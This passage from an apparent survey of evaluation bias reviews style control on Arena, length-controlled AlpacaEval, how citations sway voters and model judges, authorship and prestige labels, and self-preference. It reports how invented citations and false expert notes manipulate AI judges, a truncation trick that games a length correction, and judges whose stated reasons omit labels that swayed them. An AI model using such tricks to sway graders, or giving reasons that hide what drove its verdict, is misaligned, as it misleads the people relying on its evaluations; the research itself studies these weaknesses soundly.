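Even without hidden features, the votes may not contain enough information to separate style from strength. In the example, B's answers are always 1.2 units longer than A's, so the votes between the two models determine only B's total lead of 0.405. A split of 0.105 for strength and 0.30 for length fits the votes perfectly, but so do 0.405 for strength and 0 for length, and −0.095 for strength and 0.50 for length. The last split would put A ahead of B in strength.

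Adding more models doesn't help estimate the effect of style if each model has a fixed style. Suppose every model always wrote at its own length, and the regression used plain differences in length. An analyst could raise the length coefficient by 0.1 and lower each model's score by 0.1 times its length without changing any predicted win rate. The estimate therefore depends on models whose length varies, such as one that writes 300 words in one battle and 600 in another. A model with a rigid style adds little to the estimate, so its adjustment depends mostly on how voters reacted to other models.

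This variation can arise because a model writes 600 words when a question needs them. The regression then estimates the value of length partly from questions where length was useful, and applies that estimate to a model that writes 600 words for every question.

The estimates can also be imprecise. *RSI Arena* fitted the four style features to votes from two stages of its study. The length coefficient was 0.169 in one stage, with a 95% interval from −0.036 to 0.370, and 0.394 in the other, with an interval from 0.242 to 0.559. The intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. But if B's answers are 1.2 units longer, B is 35 points ahead of A with the lower coefficient and about 12 points behind with the higher one.

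An experiment could settle part of this. In 2024, Li and colleagues called their analysis "observational" and said they looked forward to running randomised trials of length and formatting. There is no public sign that Arena has run one. No such trial appears in its log of leaderboard changes from July 2025 to October 2026, or in the research summaries that Arena (2026) lists from November 2025 to November 2026. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks AI agents on signals such as file downloads and retries and is not such a trial, despite having "causal evaluation" in its title.

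A trial of formatting would be fairly simple. The site could remove the headings, bold type and bullet points from a random half of answers before showing them. The wording would stay the same, so any change in the win rate would be due to the layout. Length is harder to test, because an editor would have to shorten each answer and check that it had lost no facts or reasoning. Wu and Aji's experiment comes close to this, but its raters were paid and judged answers to other people's questions.

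### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Style control for votes grew out of a correction for model judges. AlpacaEval is an automated test in which a model and a fixed opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same 805 instructions, and a version of GPT-4 Turbo judges each pair of answers. The judge gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer, and the model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked what that win rate would be if the two sets of answers had the same length.

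Their regression predicts each verdict from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. The length term levels off, so making a long answer even longer adds little. After fitting the regression, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted win rates over all instructions. The opponent still gets exactly 50% against itself, so readers can interpret the corrected figure as an ordinary win rate.

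They tested the correction by varying the length of GPT-4 Turbo's answers. When they told the model to be as concise as possible while still including everything necessary, its uncorrected win rate was 22.9%. When they told it to give as much detail as possible, the rate was 64.3%. With the correction, the two rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction therefore removes most of what a developer could gain by asking for longer answers. The remaining gap could be leftover bias, or the concise answers could have been a little worse.

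The correction created a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the opponent's and about as long. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%. But because the model lost only when its answers were short, a simple version of the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length.

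Adding a penalty for large length effects reduced this to 12.2%. The trick wouldn't have helped in practice, since every version of GPT-4 on the leaderboard scored at least 30.2% with its answers intact. But it shows that a length correction can give a model credit for good answers it didn't write.

To validate the corrected scores, Dubois and colleagues compared them with Chatbot Arena. The correction raised the rank correlation between the two leaderboards from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 shared models. They call the increase significant, but their test gave a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

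The higher correlation with Arena can't show how much weight length deserves, because Arena's votes themselves favoured longer answers. Dubois and colleagues published in April 2024, four months before Arena introduced style control, so they compared their scores with rankings that hadn't been adjusted for length. They call Arena a "silver standard" and concede that internet users may focus on surface features instead of factuality. The higher correlation suggests that the GPT-4 judge had favoured length more than human voters did, or that developers had learned to exploit that bias.

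Even perfect agreement with human votes can't show that a judge is accurate. If voters and a model judge both prefer a fluent answer with a false date to a plain one with the right date, they agree, but both are wrong. Detecting the error requires checking the date, which style control doesn't do. In July 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard that ranks models by the factual accuracy of their responses as well as by votes.

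## Credit for citing sources

A reader can check a date more easily if the answer links to a page that gives it. The link only helps if someone opens the page, and a grader may reward a row of links without doing so. (A citation here is a reference from an answer to a source, not the kind that researchers collect from each other and that some organisers use to weight experts.)

A grader who gives credit for citations may be rewarding how many there are, how reputable the sources are, how well each source supports its claim, or whether the claims are true. These criteria can favour different answers. Suppose answer A has ten citations, five of which support their claims, and answer B has four, all of which do. A has more citations and more that support their claims, but B has a higher share that do, 100% compared with 50%.

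Evaluators use both of the last two measures. DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 expert-written research tasks, has a component called FACT that checks whether cited pages support the claims attached to them. Its results include citation accuracy and the number of effective citations per task, according to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). B would do better on accuracy and A on effective citations.

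Neither figure shows how many claims have no citation. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that accounts for them. It is the harmonic mean of the share of checkable claims that have a citation and the share of cited claims that the source supports, so it is low if either share is low. If A and B each make ten checkable claims, A has a citation for all of them and scores 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or 0.67. B has citations for only four and scores 2 × 0.4 × 1 / (0.4 + 1), or 0.57. If B made only those four claims, it would score 1.

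None of these scores measures whether claims are true. All ten of A's claims could be true, including the five with useless links, while one of B's could be false because its source is out of date. Ben Avraham and colleagues use the term "Citation-Alignment Fallacy" for this problem, in which a report cites its sources accurately but gets the facts wrong. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) omits FACT results and notes that FACT alone establishes neither a source's authority nor the truth of every claim.

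### Votes on search answers

The largest set of evidence on how people respond to citations comes from *Search Arena*. From March to May 2025, 11,650 people held about 24,000 conversations with pairs of unnamed AI models that search the web, and cast about 12,000 votes. The researchers added citation count to the Bradley-Terry regression, just as style control adds length.

The coefficient for citations was 0.209, compared with 0.334 for length. Longer answers have room for more citations, so the two effects may overlap. If the researchers measured citations in standard deviations, then when two models are equally strong, the one whose answer has one standard deviation more citations wins about 55% of votes, equivalent to a lead of 36 leaderboard points. The link between citations and votes was strongest for requests for analysis and not significant for requests for practical guidance.

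Gemini 2.5 Pro cited fewer sources than Gemini 2.5 Flash but scored 79 points higher. The researchers suggest that models that reason before answering filter out irrelevant pages.

*Search Arena* tested whether voters noticed bad citations. The researchers took about 100 conversations for each of eight kinds of request, kept 780 after exclusions, and downloaded more than 20,000 cited pages. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims, matched each claim with its link, and labelled the page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Human experts validated a subset of the labels. Voters favoured answers with more supporting citations (coefficient 0.285) and answers with more irrelevant ones (0.273), while contradicting citations had no significant effect. The paper concludes that users do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations.

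The two coefficients are less precise than they look. Even if all 780 conversations ended in a clear vote, each coefficient would have a margin of error of roughly ±0.14. A sample of this size could miss a noticeable preference among voters for supporting citations over irrelevant ones.

The "irrelevant" label also covers different kinds of failure. The researchers inspected such cases and found invented connections, loosely related sources, and claims that differed only slightly from the page. A voter might reasonably value a loosely related page as further reading.

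The researchers call their analysis "purely correlational". A model that searches more widely has more pages to cite and may also write a better answer, which could explain the correlation. The version of Perplexity's Sonar Pro that retrieved more web content won 63.9% of its battles on average, compared with 57.6% for the version that retrieved less. Voters may have liked what the extra pages added to the text and paid little attention to the links. When the researchers controlled for length, citation count and source type together, the models' scores moved closer together. Like style control, this may have removed some real differences in quality because, as the researchers note, citation counts may correlate with factuality and coverage.

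### The standing of the sources

With the number of citations held equal, *Search Arena* found positive coefficients for links to technology sites such as Stack Overflow (0.073), community sites and blogs (0.061), and social media (0.057). Wikipedia had a negative coefficient (−0.071). All four effects are about a third the size of the effect of citation count, or slightly smaller. Academic journals and major newspapers had no positive result, though one might expect them to win votes if voters rewarded the standing of sources.

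Voters may have been judging whether Wikipedia suited the question, so the result for Wikipedia may have little to do with its reputation. The researchers read losing answers that cited it and noticed that its articles are often long and broad, and that they are poorly suited to questions about current events. In one case, a voter asking about sports news preferred an answer that cited a news outlet's sports pages to one that cited Wikipedia.

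Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, used the same votes to test source quality more directly. For the 1,534 decisive comparisons in which both answers cited news, Yang rated the outlets using a published list that combines assessments by fact-checkers, researchers and rating services. When Yang controlled for length and number of citations, neither the quality nor the political leaning of the outlets was significantly related to the votes.

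But the models rarely cited outlets of low credibility, so voters had few chances to penalise answers for citing them. Comparing Reuters with the BBC can't show how voters would react to an answer that relied on a hoax site. News also made up only 9% of all citations. The votes provide no evidence that famous sources win approval, but they cover too few bad sources to show that a source's reputation has no effect.

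### Experiments with false references

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested whether adding references to an answer, without changing its text, makes people trust it more. In the experiment, 4,927 Americans read answers that Google's AI had written to nine questions, on topics such as gun control and vaccine schedules, and rated their trust on a seven-point scale. Those who saw references trusted the answers 0.091 points more than those who saw the same text without them. Because only the references differed, the increase came from them rather than from wider searching. It is statistically clear but very small.

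For seven of the questions, some readers saw an answer with one broken or irrelevant reference. This lowered trust by 0.021 points, which was not statistically significant. Li and Aral conclude that references increase trust even when they are invalid. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the other references in each answer were still valid. The standard error of 0.014 is also consistent with a loss of almost 0.05 points, about half the gain from having references.

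In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 participants asked GPT-4 their own questions and saw short answers with no citations, one or five. Some participants saw citations from a web search for pages relevant to the answer, while others saw only random links from earlier participants' questions. Average trust on a ten-point scale was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant, so in this setting a single citation produced most of the increase in trust.

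Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Replacing them with random links unrelated to the answer reduced that gain by 0.27 points, leaving about a third of it. These estimates are less precise than the reported significance suggests, because the regression treats ten ratings from the same person as if they came from ten people.

Participants moved the mouse over a citation, which revealed its address, in only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. Those who did tended to trust the answer less, though they may have looked because they already doubted it.

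The two experiments suggest that readers trust an answer somewhat more when it has citations, and that they lose part of that added trust when every link is wrong. Both experiments measured trust in a single answer, so neither shows how many votes an answer would gain from a false reference in a side-by-side comparison.

### Fabricated citations and model judges

A model judge without web access can't open a link, even a suspicious one. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how six model judges reacted to invented references. They took 150 pairs of answers, had a GPT-4 model add a made-up source to one answer in each pair, and asked each judge to choose again. In their printed example, the weaker answer cites a plausible but invented book, with an author, a year and a page number.

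Ye and colleagues report how often each judge kept its original verdict after the change, and how often it gave the same verdict twice when nothing had changed. The second figure matters because the judges' settings allowed some randomness. The table shows both figures as the share of verdicts that changed.

| Judge | Changed after a fake citation | Changed on plain repetition | Difference, in points |
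|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33.8% | 9.4% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 7.5% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2 | 22.1% | 9.6% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 20.4% | 11.6% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 13.5% | 8.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 15.4% | 14.4% | 1.0 |

GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts changed almost as often without a fake citation as with one. ChatGPT is the clearest case of a real effect. The repetition figures come from a larger set of 439 pairs, so the differences are approximate, and differences of a few points could be due to chance.

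The measure counts changes in either direction, so a judge that switched to the answer with the fake book would get the same result as one that became suspicious and switched away from it. In the case studies, however, judges named citations as a reason to prefer an answer. Among the forms of citation, web addresses changed the fewest verdicts, while invented books and quotations changed more.

These judges are two years old, but researchers still find the weakness in newer work. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) summarises studies, including one from 2025 by Hwang and colleagues, in which appeals to authority raised judges' scores even when the instructions were meant to counteract them. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses a test that always attaches the invented source to the wrong answer, so a judge that prefers the answer with the source has clearly made an error. In one example,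 the correct answer states, without a source, that nothing in particular happens if a phone charges past 100%. The wrong answer claims that phones die, and credits this to a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al."

Giving the judge tools to check the facts may not be enough. *Grounded but Not Immune* describes a judge that could inspect a database after an AI agent had moved its contents. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but it had also received a false note from a supposed expert, and it failed the agent with a score of 0.70. Without the note, the score was 0.99. This is one example, and the note was a verdict on the work rather than a citation, but it shows that a judge can find the right evidence and still defer to someone else's opinion.

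### AuthorityBench

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) is the largest test of how citations affect AI models, though it tests models that answer questions rather than models that grade answers. Its benchmark, AuthorityBench, contains 220,564 prompts built from true and false claims in general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Each claim appears with a real citation, with a fabricated one and with none, so the four combinations of true or false claim and real or fabricated citation can be compared with the no-citation baseline.

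Seven models responded to the prompts, four of them to a sample of 15,000. Another model, Qwen3-8B, was given the correct label for each claim and marked whether each response contained a hallucination, meaning plausible but false content. Khurana and colleagues compared its marks with human judgments of 1,500 responses and found good agreement, with a kappa of 0.83.

Averaged over true and false claims, adding a citation of either kind raised the error rate in all seven models. The most surprising results were for true claims with fabricated citations:

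| Model | Error rate on true claims with a fabricated citation | Rise over true claims alone, in points | Fabricated citation's effect on errors about false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | 22.3 | Fewer |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 37.3% | 19.6 | Fewer |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 15.0 | Fewer |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | 10.2 | More |
| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6% | 3.8 | More |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1% | 3.7 | More |
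| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3% | 3.2 | Almost none |

Khurana and colleagues describe true claims with fabricated citations as the worst condition for every model, but their own figures show that Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek V3.2 made errors more often on false claims without any citation (42.2% and 19.4%, respectively).

They interpret the results as a failure to reason well under the pressure of authority. For Llama, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku, scepticism fits the results better. A model that deferred to citations should accept more claims, both true and false, and so make fewer errors on true claims and more on false ones. These three models did the opposite. If most of the errors were wrong verdicts on the claims, the fabricated citations made these models more likely to reject a claim whether or not it was true. A judge with this habit would mark down a correct answer because its reference looked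 suspicious. The Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both true and false claims, which neither deference nor scepticism explains.

Mismatched citations may have caused some of the suspicion. Half of the citations came from a different field than the claim, so a medical journal might be cited for a point of law. DeepSeek's error rate on legal claims was 7% with legal citations and 36% with citations from other fields.

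The general-knowledge results have a more serious flaw. Error rates there reached 77% for true claims with fabricated citations, the highest in the benchmark. But these claims came from Wikipedia, which has no academic citation records, so the researchers took authors, journals and years from the other three fields to create the "real" citations. Those citations refer to real publications unrelated to the claims, so the benchmark can't show whether a genuine, relevant source would have helped in this domain.

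Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models, by up to 15.6 points for GPT-5.4 mini. Signs that a citation was invented therefore cannot explain the whole effect of including one.

The prestige of the source hardly mattered. Khurana and colleagues sorted 480 publications into four tiers, mostly by published journal rankings. Within each model, error rates for fabricated citations differed between tiers by only 0.5 to 3.7 points and never rose or fell steadily with prestige. The wording of the citation made more difference. Openings of the form "According to..." were among the two riskiest formats in five of the seven models, while a bare author name and year was the safest in six.

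These findings don't carry over directly to model judges. A model responding to a single claim has no rival answer to compare it with and no instruction to reward good sources, while some graders do have that instruction.

### Rubrics that score sources

Many tests of AI research reports include citations in their rubrics, which are lists of criteria with points attached. Some check little more than whether a report has citations. In a scoring example from *Dr. Bench* (2025), a report gets 0 on one criterion because it has no citations.

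*ICBCBench* (2026), a test of financial research reports, gives explicit credit for reputable sources. Its formula is

S = 0.8 × expert score + 0.1 × citation score + 0.1 × source score,

with each part on a scale from 0 to 100. The expert score comes from a rubric for the type of report, with 12 to 16 detailed criteria. For the citation score, the grader pairs each statement with its link and checks whether the page supports it, and a page that doesn't load counts as no support. The source score covers how recent the information is and how much authority the source has, with official bodies, financial institutions and major financial media as examples of credible sources.

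Suppose answers A and B both get 70 for content. The citation score is the percentage of citations that support their claims, which is 50 for A and 100 for B. A cites well-known institutions and gets a source score of 90, while B cites small trade websites and gets 40. Under the formula, A's total is 56 + 5 + 9 = 70, and B's is 56 + 10 + 4 = 70. The answers tie, even though half of A's citations don't support their claims, because A's sources are more reputable.

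The source score can change the total by at most 10 points, so its effect on a ranking is limited. It can still decide the order of two close competitors, and a reader who sees only the total can't tell whether it did.

Ben Avraham and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting separate scores for how well citations support a report's claims, how credible the cited websites are, and how accurate the facts are. To score accuracy, their software extracts the report's claims, writes a neutrally worded search query for each, and compares the claim with the results, whether or not the report cited anything. A report that links to famous websites but gets its facts wrong would score well on credibility and badly on accuracy. A website's reputation can still affect the accuracy score, because the software has to choose which pages to rely on when the search results disagree.

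"Standing" can also mean several things. *SourceBench* (2026), which rates the web pages that AI answers cite, has separate criteria for a named author with verifiable credentials, open ownership and funding, and the website's reputation. A little-known specialist who publishes under a real name could do well on the first two and poorly on the third. Unlike reputation alone, the first two give readers someone to hold responsible for a mistake.

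### When no one can check the claim

The argument for counting a source's standing is strongest when a grader cannot test the claim itself. A report may give a private company's revenue, for example, or describe a meeting that only a few people attended. The grader can then use the source's record, like an author's reputation, to make a starting estimate of how likely the claim is to be true.

For a cited claim, the estimate also depends on whether the source really contains it. Let s be the chance that the page supports the claim, r the chance that a claim from this source is right, and b the chance that the claim is right without any support. Then

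P(claim is true) = s × r + (1 − s) × b.

Suppose an unsupported claim is right 60% of the time. A's sources are excellent (r = 0.95), but only half of its citations support the claims they are attached to. Before anyone opens the links, a claim from A has a 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 77.5% chance of being true. B's sources are less reliable (r = 0.85), but all of its citations give support, so a claim from B has an 85% chance. A source's good record is little reason to believe a claim the source doesn't contain. A grader should therefore check support first, which is often possible even when checking the truth is not.

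Once someone has established whether a claim is true, the source's reputation adds no further information about the claim's accuracy. If a rubric awards points for correct facts and additional points for reputable sources, the additional points measure how usable the report is rather than how often it is right. There may be good reason to award them, since a bank's analysts may need sources that a client or regulator will accept.

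The value of r should come from the source's record of accuracy, not its fame. It also depends on the subject. A central bank's website is close to conclusive about the interest rate the bank has just set, because the bank decides it. The bank's forecast of next year's inflation has no such advantage, but a rubric that rates whole websites would give both pages the same authority. A grader could estimate r separately for each kind of claim by checking a sample of the source's past statements. However, the sample can include only statements that can be checked, and a source may be less careful with the rest.

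## When the judge is told who wrote the answer

An author's name can lend an answer the author's reputation, just as a link can lend it the reputation of its source. To measure the name's effect, researchers show a judge the same text more than once and change only the *authorship label*, a statement about who wrote it, which may be true or false. Some judges give different verdicts on identical input, so researchers also need repeated runs or settings that remove the randomness before they can attribute a change to the label.

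### Labels that name a model

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write 200-word blog posts for the same ten titles. The three models then judged all 30 posts under four conditions: without labels, with true labels, and with two sets of false labels that rotated the models' names. They voted for the best post under each title and rated every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness.

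Gemini gave its own posts 45% of its votes when they had no labels, 11% when they carried its name, and 51% when they carried Claude's. Claude gave its own posts 60% of its votes when they were labelled correctly and 18% when they were labelled as Gemini's. Saraf and colleagues report that these votes swung by up to 50 percentage points, but the quality ratings by at most 12.

Both figures could describe the same effect. If a judge rates two posts at 85 and 84, a label that adds two points to the lower-rated post would reverse its vote. A vote records only which post is rated higher, so many votes can change even when ratings barely move.

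The study covers only ten titles, so a swing of 50 points means that about five titles changed their winner, and the paper gives no margins of error. The votes it cites also don't support its conclusion that, under one set of false labels, judges favoured posts they believed to be their own. Gemini voted for posts labelled "Claude" and Claude voted for posts labelled "ChatGPT", which were the judges' own posts under a rival's name. The reputation of the names fits the results better, since "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them with all three judges.

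The effect was much smaller in a larger test of newer models. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested three models on four of Popov's unpublished texts, each presented under six filenames, such as "Document_from_Claude". The models scored writing quality from 0 to 10, 152 times for each combination, for a total of 10,944 scores. Filenames that credited an AI model lowered the average score by 0.09 points with GPT-6.1 Sol and by 0.20 with Gemini 4 Argon, and raised it by 0.12 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. On the same scale, the largest rating shift in Saraf and colleagues' study would be 1.2 points.

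The effects on individual texts were larger than these averages and partly cancelled out. Claude scored a sample exam answer 0.75 points higher under its own name than under a rival's, but scored a book extract 0.56 points lower. Its average scores for the four texts differed by only 1.9 points, so either effect could change their order. Four texts are too few to establish what determines the direction of the effect.

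The label's effect also depended on how Claude received the text. With the filename included in the prompt, Claude scored the exam answer 3.56 when it carried no name and 4.25 when it carried Claude's own. When Popov supplied the same text through a different Claude setup, the scores were 5.57 and 5.58. An organiser therefore can't assume that a label effect measured in one system will appear in another. In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) also found that model names had little effect on factual questions, though their pilot had only 29 such questions.

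### Experts, humans and unknown sources

A label can also describe a type of author. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) used 100 pairs of answers to questions on Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories, all written by humans. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were asked to pick the better text in each pair and give a reason. The prompt credited each text to a human, a human expert, an AI model or an unknown source. Each model judged every pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time.

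GPT-4o chose the first of two Reddit answers 62% of the time when that answer was labeled as an expert's and the second as from an unknown source, but 44% of the time when the labels were swapped, a difference of 18 points. The advantage over an unknown source was 7 points for a human and 4 for an AI model. The researchers therefore rank the labels in the order expert, human, AI model, unknown.

The lower end of this ranking is less certain than the top. A difference of 4 points on 100 pairs means that at least four verdicts changed. Even if only four changed, all in the same direction, chance would produce such a one-sided result one time in eight. The AI label beat the unknown one in all four combinations of judge and text type, but never by more than 5 points. The researchers tested the expert label only with GPT-4o on the Reddit answers, and never directly against the human label. The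 preference for human over AI authors is clearer for stories, at 16 points for GPT-4o and 22 for Gemini.

Neither judge mentioned a label in any of its reasons. They wrote about clarity, fluency and completeness instead.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six judges and added other labels, including the author's education. The table shows the results for stories. Each shift is the change in how often the judge chose the first story when the labels were swapped. A positive number means the judge favoured the human or the educated author.

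| Judge | Human or AI: shift, in points | Reasons that mention it | Educated or uneducated: shift, in points | Reasons that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 0% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 | 1.5% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 25 | 0% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

For the Reddit answers, the author's education appeared in 76% of Qwen3's reasons and 58% of Gemma's, but a human or AI source appeared in no more than 2% of any judge's reasons.

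Mentioning a label isn't good evidence of its influence either. Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on the Reddit answers, but swapping that label changed its choices by only 3 points. An auditor who relied on the written reasons would have suspected the ethnicity label and missed the source label. Swapping the labels and counting the changed verdicts is a more reliable test.

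### A false verdict from an expert

All these judges saw only the text. The false note about 200 database rows, described in the previous section, changed the score of a judge that could also inspect the evidence, even though such a judge should rely less on an expert's opinion. That example comes from *Grounded but Not Immune*, a November 2026 study that tested four judges on five sets of tasks. AI agents had already attempted the tasks, such as organising files or repairing code, and automatic checks had established whether they succeeded.

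The researchers ran each judge three times on every item and took the majority verdict. They then added a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the tasks. Even a hedged remark from someone who admitted they had only skimmed the work overturned about one in ten.

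Unlike an authorship label, the note includes a claim about what the judge should conclude. A further test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 separated the effect of the claim from the effect of the named source. A note that named a source but contained no claim had about the same effect as irrelevant text of the same length. Among notes that contained a claim, those credited to a domain expert had the most effect and those credited to an earlier AI judge had the least.

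Some deference to an expert is reasonable, since an expert's verdict is normally evidence, but deference is harder to justify once the judge has checked the result. A panel of three AI models found that in 67 to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge had investigated, stated the correct conclusion in its own words and then overruled itself. The panel wasn't fully independent, because it included Claude Opus 4.7, one of the two judges.

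Sonnet reversed 18% of its correct verdicts after reading a note that contradicted them, but only 5% when a one-line warning said that earlier reviews might be unreliable. The warning also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that Sonnet corrected from 30% to 12%. If a judge starts with 80 right verdicts out of 100, the note would make it reverse about 14 of them and correct 6 wrong ones without the warning, compared with 4 reversed and about 2 corrected with it. The warning helps under these conditions, but the note in the experiment always contradicted the judge. If real reviewers are usually right when they disagree with the judge, the warning could do more harm than good.

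### Prestige in peer review

Scientific journals faced this problem long before AI. Reviewers can see who wrote a paper in single-blind review but not in double-blind review. AI models now help review papers, and researchers have begun to audit them with a method from hiring studies, in which employers receive the same CV under different names.

In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference that had accepted half of them and rejected the other half. The researchers gave each paper one invented author and varied the author's university among eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked institutions.

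Most ratings stayed the same. For accepted papers, GPT-4o mini gave the higher rating to the highly ranked university in 15.3% of comparisons and to the lower-ranked one in 6.2%, and the rest were ties. The gap was widest with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite (25.2% versus 7.4%) and almost disappeared with Llama 3.1 70B (1.7% versus 1.1%).

Whole-number ratings can conceal a slight preference. For seven of the models, the researchers also calculated an average of all possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. On this finer scale, Ministral 8B favoured the highly ranked university in 68.6% of comparisons for accepted papers and the lower-ranked one in 26.6%, though its whole-number ratings tied 94% of the time. These percentages count every lead, even one of 0.01 points, so they don't show how large the preference was.

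The effect on decisions was modest. Alibaba's QwQ-32B model would have accepted 27 (21.4%) of the papers that the conference had rejected when they listed a highly ranked university, and 22 (17.5%) when they listed a lower-ranked one. Of the 126 papers that the conference had accepted, the model would have rejected 4 when they listed a highly ranked university and 10 when they listed a lower-ranked one.

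An author's publication record made more difference. When the author had 100 publications at leading venues instead of none, QwQ-32B, GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small each rated an accepted paper higher in over 40% of comparisons and rarely rated it lower.

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini ten papers from *PNAS* under bylines that combined 40 invented authors with four universities. The model acted as editor and as reviewer, and produced 402,500 responses in all. Quality scores were about 1.0% lower from the editor and 0.6% lower from the reviewer when a paper carried the name of Bridgewater State University or California State University, Stanislaus, rather than Harvard or Stanford.

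The reviewer also recommended rejection slightly more often for papers attributed to the less prestigious universities (7.2% versus 6.7%). This difference was only just significant, and Howell and colleagues treat it as fragile. But they expect larger effects on unpublished work, because *PNAS* had already accepted all ten papers and few were close to rejection.

The most striking result is that the reviewer's rejection rate fell by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate, when it could see the author's identity. This result is less secure than the total of 402,500 responses suggests, because the blinded comparison had only 500 responses for each prompt, from ten papers reviewed 50 times each. A difference of 1.7 percentage points in 500 responses is eight or nine rejections. The comparison between universities is much firmer, with 80,000 responses for each prompt.

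Human reviewers show a similar weakness. Howell and colleagues cite a randomised trial at a leading economics journal, in which double-blind review lowered acceptance rates for authors from highly ranked institutions. The trial is strong evidence because it involved real submissions and decisions. But the audit of GPT-4o mini had no human reviewers reading the same papers, so it can't show whether prestige affects the model more or less than people.

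Howell and colleagues argue that a university's name carries no information about a paper when the text is identical, so any effect of the name is bias. That is true for the experimenters, who assigned the names at random. But a reviewer doesn't know the names are random, and a paper's text doesn't show everything about the work, such as whether the laboratory kept proper records. An institution's track record could be reasonable evidence about that.

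A name's influence is much harder to defend when reviewers are rating qualities they can see in the text. Popov cites an experiment in which a Nobel laureate's name on a paper raised referees' ratings of its novelty, relevance and even the clarity of its writing. Even where prestige is fair evidence, an editor who also knows the author's name may count it twice, once through the referees' ratings and again in their own judgment.

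### Self-preference without names

Hiding the names, as Arena does for its voters, can remove only the part of a bias that depends on the name. *Self-preference*, the tendency of a model judge to favour its own answers, is a good test of how much bias remains, because a judge could favour its own style of writing without identifying the author.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question from best to worst, without names and in random order. To separate self-preference from real quality, the researchers compared judgments of the same answer:

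self-preference = average place from the seven other judges − place from the answer's own model

A positive number means a model ranked its own answer closer to first place than the other models did. The average difference was 1.22 places. The table shows each model's result, with average places calculated from the study's figures. The last column covers 200 of the questions, for which the models ranked the answers both with and without names.

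| Model | Place from itself | Place from the others | Self-preference | Change when names were shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 | −0.12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 | −0.11 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 | −0.08 |
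| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 | −0.06 |

On those 200 questions, self-preference averaged 1.240 places with the names hidden and 0.094 places less with the names shown. Hiding the names therefore did not reduce self-preference in this test.

The names may still have affected the rankings. If a respected name moves an answer up one place with all eight judges, the difference between its own model's ranking and the others' stays the same, so the measure of favouritism doesn't detect a reputation that all the judges share. Claude Opus 5 also had almost no room to show more favouritism, since it already ranked itself first nearly every time.

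Ansari and colleagues suggest that judges respond to familiar style, formatting or habits of reasoning. A judge may also still hold the medical beliefs that shaped its own answer, including the mistaken ones. The doctors' review of the answers was incomplete, so GPT-5.6 Sol could in principle have been right about its answers and the other seven models wrong. But the eight models can't all have been right about themselves. If they had been, the places they gave their own answers would average 4.5, as the places in any ranking of eight do, but they average 3.4.

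### Uncertainty that looks like self-preference

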